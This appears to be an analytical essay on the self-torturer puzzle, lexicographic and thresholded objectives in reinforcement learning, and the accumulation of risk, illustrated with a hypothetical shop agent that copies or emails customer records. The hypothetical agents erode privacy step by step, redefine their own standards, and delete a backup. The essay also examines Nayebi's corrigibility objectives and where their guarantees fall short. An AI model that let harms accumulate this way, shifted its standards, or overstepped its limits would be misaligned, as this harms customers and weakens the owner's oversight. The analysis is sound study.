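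White thinks the permission to stop needs limits. Suppose you are in your office, working on an article you could easily finish at home, while a nearby power station is leaking radiation. Typing is part of a vague project of yours, but that does not make it reasonable to stay. A natural limit would require you to take an option that clearly helps one of your projects when refusing it would make no appreciable difference to any other, but it would also require the self-torturer to take the money every time.

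In the symposium, Andreou doubts that every moment can be free of fault. Someone can be frittering away her life at three o'clock on a Tuesday, even if nothing she completes at that moment does any damage. She may be irrational at that moment because of what she is doing over a longer period.

Sarah Paul objects that Tenenbaum's principles put few limits on how people revise their ends, so someone who lowers a standard whenever it becomes inconvenient never fails to pursue an end they still hold. Tenenbaum regards this as a defect of the will, which need not involve any irrational action. An AI agent that redefined "enough privacy" after every copy could likewise meet its current standard all year.

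### Judging each setting against the whole range

Under White's own solution, the man may advance only if that step could have belonged to a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he actually made one. The rule applies when he could foresee the choices ahead and nothing unexpected has happened since. If he could have stopped at 300 and clearly prefers it to 800, then planning to reach 800 would have been foolish, so he may not move from 799 to 800. If 799 and 800 were the only settings on offer, he could take 800 and the extra money.

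White bases this on responsibility. Suppose you promise to bring home milk, but the shop on your way is shut when you get there. You have an excuse if it closed early, but if you missed it because you went to the pub, you must walk to the late-night shop, although the walk is just as long, because you are responsible for the whole evening. In the same way, a man who moves the dial from 399 to 400 is turning it from 0 to 400, and he has to defend the whole turn.

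Portmore asks why any of this should matter to a man at 900 who does not care what he might once have planned, if being rational only means serving his current preferences. The objection is fair when the man acts only for himself. It is weaker when an agent acts for a principal, because the principal can hold the agent to account for the whole run, whatever the agent prefers.

Andreou thinks the man's final setting, 1,000, is bad because it is terrible, whereas the usual description says his mistake is ending up with something he likes less than what he started with. He likes every setting less than some other one, so his ranking can't explain what is especially bad about 1,000. Andreou distinguishes ranking options against each other from placing them in categories such as "terrible" or "great", and argues that categories can guide a choice when rankings are circular.

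In Philosophical Inquiries, Andreou adds that the self-torturer should aim for the highest category available. If setting 0 is satisfactory and setting 20 is great, stopping at 0 is a mistake. Sorting outcomes into categories could help an owner who cannot rank two nearly identical outcomes but knows which outcomes she would call a disaster.

### One more step past the limit

The man's reasons for stopping at 300 are about equally good reasons for stopping at 301, and moving from one to the other looks harmless. MacIntosh suggests choosing a random number from a region that is clearly safe. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be wrong with going one step past the random number, if that is safe too. They see no need for an exact limit. People who take a break from an important memo to browse the web usually stop in time to finish it, without any special method.

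Michael Bratman, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, is less confident. If the man plans to stop at 25 but continues when he gets there, he has little reason to think he will stop at 26, so he should expect to reach the top setting and regret it. They reply that a rational person can expect to stop somewhere, because the top setting is plainly unacceptable.

Who is right depends on how the person at the dial makes decisions. Tenenbaum and Raffman are right about people who stop. But someone who only compares $10,000 with an increase he cannot feel will reach the same answer at setting 26 as at setting 25. An AI agent that applies the same instructions to each new case will probably do the same, unless something in its record changes the comparison.

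An arbitrary limit also costs very little. By stopping at 300 instead of 301, the man gives up $10,000 out of $3,010,000, a third of one per cent. If 300 and 301 are both in Elson's zone, neither is clearly better, so it hardly matters which he picks, provided he does not choose again every week.

A limit is less useful to someone who has already passed it. White concedes that once the man has gone beyond every sensible stopping point, it may be impossible to say whether planning to reach 998 would have been more or less unreasonable than planning to reach 999. White suggests asking instead what the man could reasonably have planned at some time after he started.

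### Which protected values are like the dial

The puzzle is most relevant when a value wears away gradually, has no clear point at which the loss becomes unacceptable, and is hard to restore. Many values an agent should protect don't meet all three conditions.

| Protected value | How an agent could erode it | Is there a sharp limit? | Can the owner restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' trust in a firm's emails | Each message is slightly pushier than the last | No | Slowly, if at all |
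| Honesty of weekly progress reports | Each report rounds up a little more | No | She can correct the figures, but readers may stay suspicious |
| Tidiness of shared files | Each task leaves a few more duplicates | No | Yes, with a day's work |
| A monthly spending cap | Each purchase uses up some of it | Yes, a stated sum | Only if sellers give refunds |
| Secrecy of a password | One disclosure is enough | Yes | She can change it, but not undo its use |

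Trust and honest reporting most resemble the self-torturer's dial. Untidy files are less worrying because the owner can see the mess and have someone clean it up, whereas the self-torturer can never turn the dial back. With the spending cap, a running total shows which purchase exceeds it.

The password illustrates another difference, which Elson explains with the example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn (a pile of stones that marks a path) before nightfall. Once it is too late to finish, carrying more stones is pointless. Similarly, keeping a password from a second stranger achieves little once the first has published it. But the self-torturer's pain gets worse with every advance, however late, and every further pushy email adds to the harm. So an agent that has already gone too far in either case still has good reason to stop.

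The shop's log resembles the dial in most ways. It grows gradually, no particular number of records marks the start of a disaster, and nobody can take back what a thief has copied. But each record adds some harm whether or not anyone notices, so the owner's preferences need not be circular. Even if she cannot judge the harm from a single copy, she can use Carlson's method and compare logs of 0, 500, 1,000 records and so on. With the harm figures used earlier, she would prefer each log up to 2,500 records to all the shorter ones, but find 3,000 worse than 2,500, so she would tell the agent to stop at 2,500. The agent should then leave out the next customer's record, however harmless one more copy looks, because the owner chose the limit by comparing logs across the whole range.

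## Lexicographic objectives: what ranking one value first protects

The owner could also say that privacy always comes before staff time, which is a blunter instruction than a limit of 2,500 records. Such an objective is called lexicographic because it ranks values the way a dictionary, or lexicon, orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because A comes before B, whatever the later letters are. The second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

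Write p for the number of customers whose records are outside the shared log, and t for the minutes of staff time saved. With privacy ranked first, an outcome (p, t) is better than (p′, t′) if p > p′, or if p = p′ and t > t′. Suppose the log is empty and the agent has three ways to deal with a customer's faulty kettle:

| Option | Customers outside the log (p) | Minutes saved (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the customer's full record | 9,999 | 10 |
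| Log the fault without naming the customer | 10,000 | 3 |
| Log nothing | 10,000 | 0 |

The agent drops the first option because it is worse on privacy. The other two tie on privacy, so the agent chooses between them by staff time and logs the fault without a name. It would make the same choice even if copying the record saved ten hours.

An agent that follows this order exactly will never choose an option that lowers p, however much it would gain in other values, as long as another option leaves p unchanged. By the telescoping argument, applied to privacy alone, p is therefore at least as high at the end of the year as on 1 January. Under this ranking, the agent whose score kept rising until no customer had any privacy left would have refused the first copy.

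The proof assumes that the agent knows what each option will do, that p really measures privacy, and that a harmless option exists. If a court orders the shop to hand over some records, every option harms privacy, and the agent can only choose the smallest loss.

A large penalty is not quite equivalent to a ranking. If the penalty for each exposed customer is 1,000 minutes, a copy that exposes one customer but saves 1,001 minutes is still worth making. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example of a ranking that is hard to express as a single reward, because the agent may always find a case where enough of a lesser good outweighs a greater one. A penalty can imitate a ranking only if the agent's possible gain has a known maximum.

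### The price of a strict ranking

In the kettle example, two options tied on privacy because p is a whole number. Suppose the owner instead uses a finer measure, the expected number of customers whose details will reach the wrong person. Sending an email now counts as a tiny risk, since somebody might read it over the customer's shoulder, and so does looking up an order. Options then rarely tie, so the agent decides almost everything by tiny differences in privacy and ignores staff time. The top-ranked option is usually to leave the customer's message unanswered.

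Skalse and colleagues trained agents to minimize a cost first and then to maximize reward without raising that cost. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid containing unsafe squares, and one move in ten went in a random direction. One of the agents trained this way was the safest of all the methods tested, but it earned no reward. Because a random move could send an agent into any unsafe square it passed, staying away from the goal may have been the best policy under this ranking, or the agent may have failed to find a good route. Two other agents trained this way earned more reward than any other constrained method in the test.

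In another test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the ranking reduced reward less. One ranked learner kept the cart fairly safe while earning about as much reward as ordinary methods that ignored safety. The two learners that improved safety the most earned less.

### Slack at every step

Designers usually respond by adding slack, ε, the amount of the higher-ranked value that the agent may give up to serve a lower one. At each step the agent considers only the options whose p is within ε of the best available, and picks the one that saves the most time.

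One step can then lower p by at most ε, so N steps can lower it by at most Nε. The agent will reach that maximum if using the full slack saves time at every step. In the shop, a slack of one record per step lets the agent copy a different customer's record at each of 6,000 steps. The agent obeys its ranking throughout, but 6,000 customers lose their privacy when the owner had allowed for the loss of only one customer's.

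Slack also gives the agent circular preferences like the self-torturer's. Whenever one log is a single record longer than another, the agent treats the two as tied on privacy and prefers the longer one. Yet it would choose an empty log over one with 6,000 records, because that difference far exceeds the slack.

If the owner instead grants the slack only once, for the whole year, the agent compares complete plans. The best plan for privacy copies no records, so any plan within ε of it exposes at most ε customers, however many steps it has. With ε set at 2,500, the agent copies 2,500 records and stops. No per-step slack would achieve this. Dividing 2,500 records evenly over 6,000 decisions allows about 0.42 of a record per decision, so the agent could never copy one. Raising the slack to a full record per decision would permit every copy.

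Skalse and colleagues define both kinds of slack. They apply one to an agent's whole policy, meaning its complete rule for choosing actions, and the other, which they call tolerance and write as τ, to each choice of action. They prove that an agent using their method with tolerance τ can end up losing as much as τ/(1−γ) of the top-ranked reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards: a reward one step away is multiplied by γ, two steps away by γ², and so on. Adding up a loss of τ at every step gives

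τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1−γ)

This is Nε for an endless run with discounting. If γ is 0.999, the agent can lose 1,000 times the tolerance.

They also prove that their method learns to follow the ranking exactly if τ is smaller than the smallest nonzero gap between the long-run values of any two actions. They call this condition "quite strong", since a designer generally cannot know that gap in advance. A τ this small also defeats the purpose of slack, which is to let lower values count. In the shop the gap is one record, and a tolerance below one record never lets the agent copy anybody's record.

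### "Good enough" thresholds

A threshold, unlike slack, is a fixed level of the top value beyond which further improvement stops counting. If the owner sets it at 7,500 customers outside the log, all states with 7,500 or more tie on privacy. The agent makes the first 2,500 copies to save time and then refuses the next, because it would take p below the threshold. The total loss is limited because the threshold doesn't move, whereas slack is measured from the best option available at each step.

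Gábor and colleagues brought thresholds into ranked reinforcement learning in 1998, and Vamplew and colleagues later developed the method. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the central formula as min(τ, Q), where τ is the threshold and Q is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from now on if it takes a given action.

Because Q covers only the future, a threshold on it can fail in the shop. Suppose each copy earns a privacy reward of −1, and the owner sets the threshold at −2,500. When the agent considers its first copy, Q is −1, because it could make this copy and then no more. That is well above −2,500, so copying counts as good enough. At the 6,000th copy, Q is −1 again because the 5,999 earlier copies are in the past, so the agent never reaches the threshold. To make the threshold work, the designer has to include the number of records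 already copied in what the agent evaluates.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier methods for such problems were heuristics without guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. These methods lack guarantees because the Bellman equation, the usual basis for planning one step at a time, does not apply. The equation values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the next state. This is awkward for a threshold, because whether copying one more record is acceptable depends on how many the agent has already copied.

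### Losses too small or too late to count

An agent can have unintended slack. Skalse and colleagues mention in their appendix that a designer could create slack just by storing values at low precision, so that small differences are rounded away. Any agent that measures privacy imprecisely already has slack of this kind.

Whether strict ranking limits the drift depends on what the agent rounds. Suppose an agent that strictly ranks privacy first can measure exposure only to the nearest ten customers. If it rounds the total, a log of one to four records looks like zero, but a log of five looks like ten, so the agent refuses to make the fifth copy. If it rounds the effect of each copy instead, every copy looks like zero and it never stops. An LLM is rounding the effect of each copy when it treats the privacy harm from copying a single record as negligible.

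In Skalse and colleagues' hardest test, agents had to drive a car through a busy junction, with avoiding collisions ranked above reaching the destination. Agents trained with every method crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, yet they still got better at reaching the destination. The researchers describe this as failing "gracefully", because the agents improved on the second objective. This is worrying for somebody who ranked safety first, because an agent that cannot tell which actions are safer may treat them all as tied and choose between them using its lower-ranked goal.

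A step can also leave the top value untouched today but remove the means of protecting it later. Suppose a second agent manages the shop's files. It ranks the number of surviving customer records first and storage costs second. Deleting the backup saves money and leaves all 10,000 records intact. If the agent compares only immediate effects, keeping and deleting the backup tie on surviving records, so it deletes the backup. If the main disk later fails, every record is lost.

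Ranking expected long-run effects avoids this. If the disk has a 1% chance of failing during the year, deleting the backup lowers the expected number of surviving records by 100, and no saving on storage can make up for that. But this ranking also makes exact ties rare again. Installing an update or moving a file slightly changes the chance of losing a record, so storage costs would almost never affect the decision. The designer needs slack again, and the bound of τ/(1−γ) already applies to an agent that compares long-run values. At each step, the agent can accept a plan slightly worse than the best one still available, and by the next step the best available plan may be slightly worse too. Looking ahead therefore protects the backup but does not stop the losses allowed by slack from adding up. Ranking by expected values also raises the question of how a strict priority should treat small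 probabilities of disaster.

### Nayebi's ranked safety objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a ranking to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by humans. The agent has five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects.
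5. Do the task.

Nayebi measures side effects by how far an action changes the agent's expected scores on a list of other goals. If the list includes being able to restore lost records, deleting the backup counts as a side effect on the day it happens.

The agent multiplies each of the five objectives' scores by a weight and adds the results, rather than comparing the objectives one by one. The gaps between the weights are meant to make the sum behave like a ranking. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the designer wants any side effect of 0.1 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, to outweigh the task. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can then satisfy Nayebi's conditions for a single decision. A side effect of 0.1, weighted at 21, lowers the sum by 2.1 points, and the most the agent can gain on the task is 2. But a side effect of 0.05 lowers the sum by only 1.05 points, so a large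 enough gain on the task can outweigh it. The weights therefore leave room for side effects of up to just under 0.1 at each step. Raising the weight on side effects lowers this limit but does not bring it to zero, so some side effects can still be outweighed unless they have a minimum size.

Having the agent wait for approval would not protect the shop's customers either. The agent would ask the owner about each copy, and she would approve each one, which is how the problem arose. Corrigibility preserves her ability to refuse, but she would still need a reason to do so.

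Nayebi does address one kind of gradual loss directly. A "control meter" runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that humans have lost control of the agent. Each action raises the reading by a risk rating that the designer has assigned to it, plus random noise. A corrigible agent may never choose an action that would raise the expected reading more than doing nothing would. The rule allows no excess, however small, so small steps cannot add up to an expected loss of control that inaction would have avoided. But this protection depends on the designer's ratings, which are fixed. If an action becomes riskier the more often the agent repeats it, its rating goes out of date, like the shop's price for a copied record.

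The central theorem for runs of many steps allows for agents that have learned their objectives imperfectly and plan imperfectly. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The limit is a product of three factors. One is the size of the errors, another shrinks as the safety margins between the weights grow, and the last grows with the number of steps T:

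1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

Discounting makes the last factor grow this quickly. If γ is 0.1, the agent gives a lie ten steps from now one ten-billionth of the weight of a lie today, so even a very small planning error could allow that lie.

A value of γ close to 1 would slow the growth, but the theorem's other assumptions rule it out. Nayebi requires every safety margin to exceed 2Bγ/(1−γ), where B is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The margin for side effects is smaller than the weight on side effects, which is the smallest of the four. So B is more than four times that margin, and the requirement can be met only if 8γ/(1−γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. The shop's agent takes 6,000 steps. At γ = 0.1, the last factor passes a billion after ten steps, so the theorem can give any assurance about those ten only if the errors are roughly a billion times smaller than the margins.

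The theorem's limit on loss of control is also weak over a long run. If none of the failures above occurs, the probability that the control meter ever passes a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). With T = 6,000 steps, this bound is above 99.99% for every level on the meter. It is this loose because it allows for noise that could move the meter across its whole range in one step. If the meter started at 0 and no step could move it by more than a thousandth, the same type of inequality would limit the chance of ever passing the halfway mark to less than one in a billion.

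These are upper limits, and a real agent might do far better, but they mean the proof gives little reason for confidence in an agent that works for months. Nayebi acknowledges part of the difficulty, noting that the proposed ways of measuring honesty and side effects work on chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and that extending them to agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data. Nayebi also suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but larger weights alone cannot satisfy the requirement, because they raise B as well as the margins.

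### Firm limits in the rules for Claude and GPT

Ranking one value strictly first sacrifices little of the others when options can only satisfy or violate that value. For example, nearly every option complies with a rule against helping to build weapons, so nearly all options tie on that rule and the choice among them can depend on the lower-ranked values. AI companies combine firm rules of this kind with extensive weighing of values against each other.

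Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) consists mostly of factors and priorities for the company's model, Claude, to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments". It also sets hard constraints, which are things Claude should never do, such as provide significant help to a bioweapons attack. A further priority falls between the constraints and the weighing. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks for Claude's ethics to operate "with a priority on broad safety", mainly because the attempt to give Claude good values might fail.

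OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these often conflict, so the document is necessarily about tradeoffs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The Spec also has a different kind of strict ordering, a chain of command that determines whose instructions take precedence.

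Copying a customer's record into a staff log is far less serious than a bioweapons attack, so the shop's model has to weigh it against other considerations. OpenAI's guidance on consequences and side effects bears most directly on accumulated small compromises. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and OpenAI has expanded its advice on controlling and communicating side effects. A large, loosely guarded log is a foreseeable consequence of copying 6,000 records, but hardly of copying one. Whether the guidance helps therefore depends on whether the model applies it to each copy separately or to the whole year's copying. Anthropic's approach leaves the same choice open, since a holistic judgement about one copy can still leave out the other 5,999.

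Mowshowitz notes with regret that OpenAI has also moved the control of side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Anthropic's model Opus judged that the change made no practical difference. Another addition forbids the model from getting round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. This would stop the shop's agent from having another agent make a forbidden copy, but none of the copies it makes is forbidden.

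The owner can change that by having the application's developer add an instruction that the log must never hold more than 2,500 records. OpenAI lets developers direct how the model behaves in their applications, within its boundaries. The 2,501st copy would then break a rule, so the agent would not have to weigh whether to make it. The owner should still check the log, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

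## Acceptable risks that add up to an unacceptable one

Suppose the shop's owner gets rid of the shared log. The agent now emails each customer's record to the one member of staff who will finish the job, which still saves ten minutes. Each email has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious leak, perhaps by reaching a stranger who misuses the details. If what happens to one email doesn't affect the others, the chance of sending the year's 6,000 emails without a serious leak is 0.9999^6,000, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one is about 45%.

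To hold that chance to 1%, the owner would need each email to carry a risk of only about 1 in 600,000. Nobody could tell that risk from 1 in 10,000 by looking at a single email, but the average wait for a first leak would be a century at the lower rate and twenty months at the higher one.

The 6,000th email is exactly as dangerous as the first, so an estimate of the risk per email that was right in January is still right in December. This differs from the case of the log, where rising harm caused the trouble.

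### Linked risks

The total risk also depends on how the risks are linked. Suppose the only danger is a flaw in the mail server that would expose every email, and the chance that the flaw exists is 1 in 10,000. Each email is as risky as before, but the chance of any leak during the year is now also 1 in 10,000. If the flaw exists, all 6,000 records leak.

At the other extreme, suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 emails the shop sends in a year contain customer records, and a thief will steal exactly one of the 10,000 at random. Each record again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, but the chance that some record leaks is 60%.

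| How the 6,000 risks are linked | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of records leaked |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw exposes all of them or none | 0.01% | 0.6 |
| Sixty separate flaws, each exposing 100 records or none | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Independent | 45% | 0.6 |
| Only one can ever leak | 60% | 0.6 |

The average is the same in every row because averages add up whether or not the risks are linked. An owner who cares only about the average number of customers harmed can therefore ignore whether the risks are linked. If she mainly wants to avoid ever having to report a leak, she should prefer the single shared flaw, but if only a mass leak would ruin her, she should prefer almost any other arrangement.

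Uncertainty about the size of a risk also links the individual risks. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the emails are perfectly safe and that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking. Her estimate for any one email is still 1 in 10,000, but her estimate for the year falls to 35%.

### Putting one value absolutely first

An owner who simply weighs leaks against staff time can judge the emails one at a time. Suppose each leak is as bad as losing L minutes of staff time. One email is worth sending if L/10,000 is less than ten minutes, so L must be below 100,000. The year's emails are worth sending if 0.6 × L is less than 60,000 minutes, which gives the same limit. She can't consistently approve each email and reject the total unless a second leak would hurt more than the first or she dislikes risk itself.

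An owner who says that no amount of staff time could justify a serious leak has to decide what this means for an email that will probably not cause one. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended it to any view on which one consideration outweighs every amount of another.

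Huemer finds three possible answers. One is to forbid any risk of a leak, but then the owner forbids nearly everything, because almost any action has some chance of causing one. Huemer's example is an absolute duty to keep promises. Whatever you do now, you might be breaking a promise you have forgotten, so every action would be wrong.

If she forbids only what is certain to cause a leak, her rule is idle, since hardly anything is certain.

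The remaining option is a threshold rule, under which the agent may take risks below some level t if the benefits are large enough, but never risks above it. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells Smith and Jackson's example as an objection to this rule. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Your moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens others by accident, and you don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately. Suppose t is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but not both, because shooting both carries a 17% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

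Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem, because permission to take each risk does not amount to permission to take them all. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the shop's agent may send any single email, but the total risk passes the threshold at the eleventh.

### "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong"

Huemer thinks the threshold view violates a principle called "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses matter in cases like one of Huemer's examples, where a bomb disposal expert can make a bomb safe by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. The example doesn't contradict the principle, because cutting the red wire is not appropriate if she also cuts the blue one.

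Each record copied into the log made the other copies more dangerous, as with cutting the wires. The emails, however, do not affect one another, so if each is appropriate regardless of the rest, applying the principle to each in turn means approving all 6,000.

A defender of thresholds can reply that the emails are linked because they use up the same allowance of risk, so the eleventh email is wrong if the agent has already sent ten. Huemer grants that this sounds plausible for two acts but thinks it fails for long series. A court might convict people only when the chance of their innocence is below a thousandth of t, which is 1 in 10,000 if t is 10%. That seems extremely careful, yet after 1,054 convictions at that level of doubt, the chance that the court had punished an innocent person would exceed 10%, and it would have to stop. A large society holds millions of trials, so it could have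 no criminal justice unless it demanded near certainty of guilt.

It is also unclear whose risks to count. If a jury must count the risks taken by every other jury, the standard of proof rises towards certainty as the trials go on. If it counts only its own, a jury that has already convicted one person with a 4% chance of innocence may need 99% certainty in its next trial, where a new jury needs only 95%.

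These objections are weaker in the shop. Abolishing the courts would be a disaster, whereas stopping the emails means losing ten minutes each time. And one owner is responsible for everything her agents do, so she can count all their risks together. If she split the work among ten agents, each would have only a 6% chance of causing a leak in its own 600 emails, but her total risk would still be 45%. Whether the principle holds for long sequences therefore matters less than whether its conditions are met. Once she cares about the yearly total, whether each email is appropriate depends on the others, so the principle is still true but doesn't justify sending them all.

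Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If an act that is sure to cause a leak gets a large but finite penalty W, an act with probability p of causing one gets a penalty of p × W. Because W is finite, saving enough staff time will outweigh even a sure leak.

### What each person is owed

Another defence keeps the threshold but applies it to each person separately. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that the problem disappears if a prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. On their view, you may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than a 9% chance of being wrongly killed. No particular person can object to the 17% chance that at least one skier is wrongly killed.

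Privacy seems to fit this defence well, since each customer has a claim over her own record. But the defence would allow the agent to send all 6,000 emails, because no customer faces more than a 1 in 10,000 risk and so nobody has grounds to object to the 45% chance of at least one leak. An owner who set her limit for the sake of each customer might accept that. If she meant to avoid any leak at all, the defence amounts only to a claim that her concern was misplaced.

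It does limit risks that fall repeatedly on the same person. A customer whose record the agent emails 300 times has about a 3% chance of a leak. The limit also applies to the shared log, because each new entry raised the risk for everyone already in it. The first customer could reasonably have complained about the 6,000th copy.

Huemer objects that applying the threshold person by person can favour killing more people. Suppose t is 10% and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it, along with its million innocent inhabitants. The threshold forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. Any sensible version of the defence would need a further rule about numbers, which would bring back the total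 that the defence was meant to avoid.

Some protected values also belong to nobody in particular. If each new drainage canal in a marsh carries a small chance of killing off its last herons, the combined risk doesn't violate any person's claim. A limit based on individual claims would therefore allow digging to continue until the herons were gone.

### Judging each choice separately

Critics also complain that any threshold is arbitrary, since there is no good reason to forbid a 28% risk but allow a 27% one. Tarsney answers with stochastic dominance, a rule for comparing gambles. One option dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it offers at least as high a chance of an outcome at least that good, and for some level a higher chance. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the second ticket does better when the coin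 lands heads.

Suppose you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Seeing the game is worth 20 points to you and painting is worth 5. If you did promise, keeping your word is worth more than any number of points, and breaking it is worse than losing any number.

If there is a 50% chance that you promised, painting gives you a 50% chance of the best possible outcome and a 50% chance of 5 points. The game gives you a 50% chance of 20 points and a 50% chance of the worst possible outcome, so painting dominates. If the chance that you promised is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game gives you a 51% chance of at least 20 points and painting gives you only a 49% chance. The threshold of one half therefore follows from the comparison rather than from someone's choice.

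This threshold is very loose. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not feel free to convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and treats dominance as a minimum to which stricter rules could be added. Even if the owner treated the whole year's emails as a single choice, their combined 45% risk would fall below the threshold.

Tarsney answers the agglomeration problem by denying that a series of choices has any moral value of its own. On this view, if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both, and the 17% is irrelevant. The case is more awkward when a single bullet can hit both skiers. Tarsney says you are still making two choices with one movement, provided you could also have shot them separately. If you can only shoot both or neither, you are making one choice, and shooting both is forbidden.

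This difference could easily arise in practice for an AI agent, which might send 6,000 emails one by one or run a short program that sends them all. Under Tarsney's view, with a threshold stricter than one half, the agent would be allowed to run the program if the software also let it send single emails, but not if its only options were "send all" and "send none", even though the customers would face the same risks in both cases.

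Tarsney concedes that this is counterintuitive but uses a chain of cases to argue that the alternatives are worse. It seems fine for one person to run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. If so, it seems fine for a thousand people to do so independently, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is then 99.996%. It is a small step from there to one person taking all thousand risks, first separately, then all at once, then by pressing a single button. At the end of the chain, someone knowingly kills ten innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolute prohibition forbids.

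One could reject the step from the thousand people to the one person. Tarsney objects that a person could then be forbidden to take a risk because she had used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget" than somebody else. This seems odd as a fact about morality, but it is an ordinary instruction to give an agent, because an owner can limit the agent's total risk without claiming that morality sets the limit.

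### Absolute priority without a threshold

Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that the problem extends beyond probability thresholds. It affects any moral theory that always gives a verdict, permits some risky acts, and absolutely forbids others based on their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes, regardless of the alternatives. Enough permitted acts can together carry the same risks as a forbidden one, so the theory must treat the series and the single act differently even though they are morally equivalent. Lee-Stronach's example is a society that each week accepts a permissible risk of causing a child to be tortured, until the accumulated risk is one it would never have accepted.

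One way to avoid this problem is to use the strict ranking of expected values discussed earlier, which compares options instead of setting a threshold. But as Lee-Stronach acknowledges, this ranking lets the slightest chance of doing right outweigh any amount of good.

The other solution is to limit how much the lesser good can count in total. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) also defends absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on, no number of headaches adds up to 2, so a death that counts as 2 is worse than any number of them. But a small enough risk of death can still be worth taking to prevent a headache.

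Applying this idea to the emails gives the agent a stopping point. Suppose a leak counts as a loss of 1, the first ten minutes saved count as a gain of 0.0009, and each later saving counts for 0.1% less than the one before. The savings together can never reach 0.9, so no amount of saved staff time justifies a leak that is certain to happen. The agent would stop after about 2,200 emails, when the next saving falls below 0.0001, the expected loss from the risk of a leak in one email. The total risk by then is about 20%. However, the agent has to remember how much time it has already saved. If it treats each email as the first, it counts every saving as 0.0009 and never stops.

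Saving a colleague ten minutes seems to matter just as much when other colleagues have already saved some time. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good can depend on whether you are also doing wrong, so benefits count for less when they compete with a prohibition. That explains why a leak should reduce the value of the time saved, but it is less clear why the 2,000th saving should count for less than the first.

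### Risks small enough to ignore

People who rank lives above headaches still drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, uses decision theory to defend such rankings. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes the proposal as leaving sufficiently improbable outcomes out of the decision. If the drive has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody and you may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million, you can leave the possible death out and compare the drive with the headache.

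An agent could ignore the same small risk so many times that the total becomes unacceptable. If each of 6,000 decisions has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a death, the overall chance of a death is about 1 in 1,700, roughly 3,000 times the level small enough to ignore. An agent that discards each risk before moving on to the next decision won't notice this because it never adds the risks up.

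Smith shows that the same problem can arise within one decision. Suppose a pile holds 10 million identical pills, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. A pill taken at random has a 1 in a million chance of being poisoned, which is too high to ignore. But each particular poisoned pill has only a 1 in 10 million chance of being taken, so if you list the ten poisonings as separate outcomes, you may ignore every one. If you list all 10 million pills separately, you may ignore every possible outcome and have nothing left to base a decision on.

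Lee-Stronach's remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most likely outcome of the same act, so at least one outcome always remains to be considered. Smith replies that which outcomes can be ignored may still change when someone divides them more finely.

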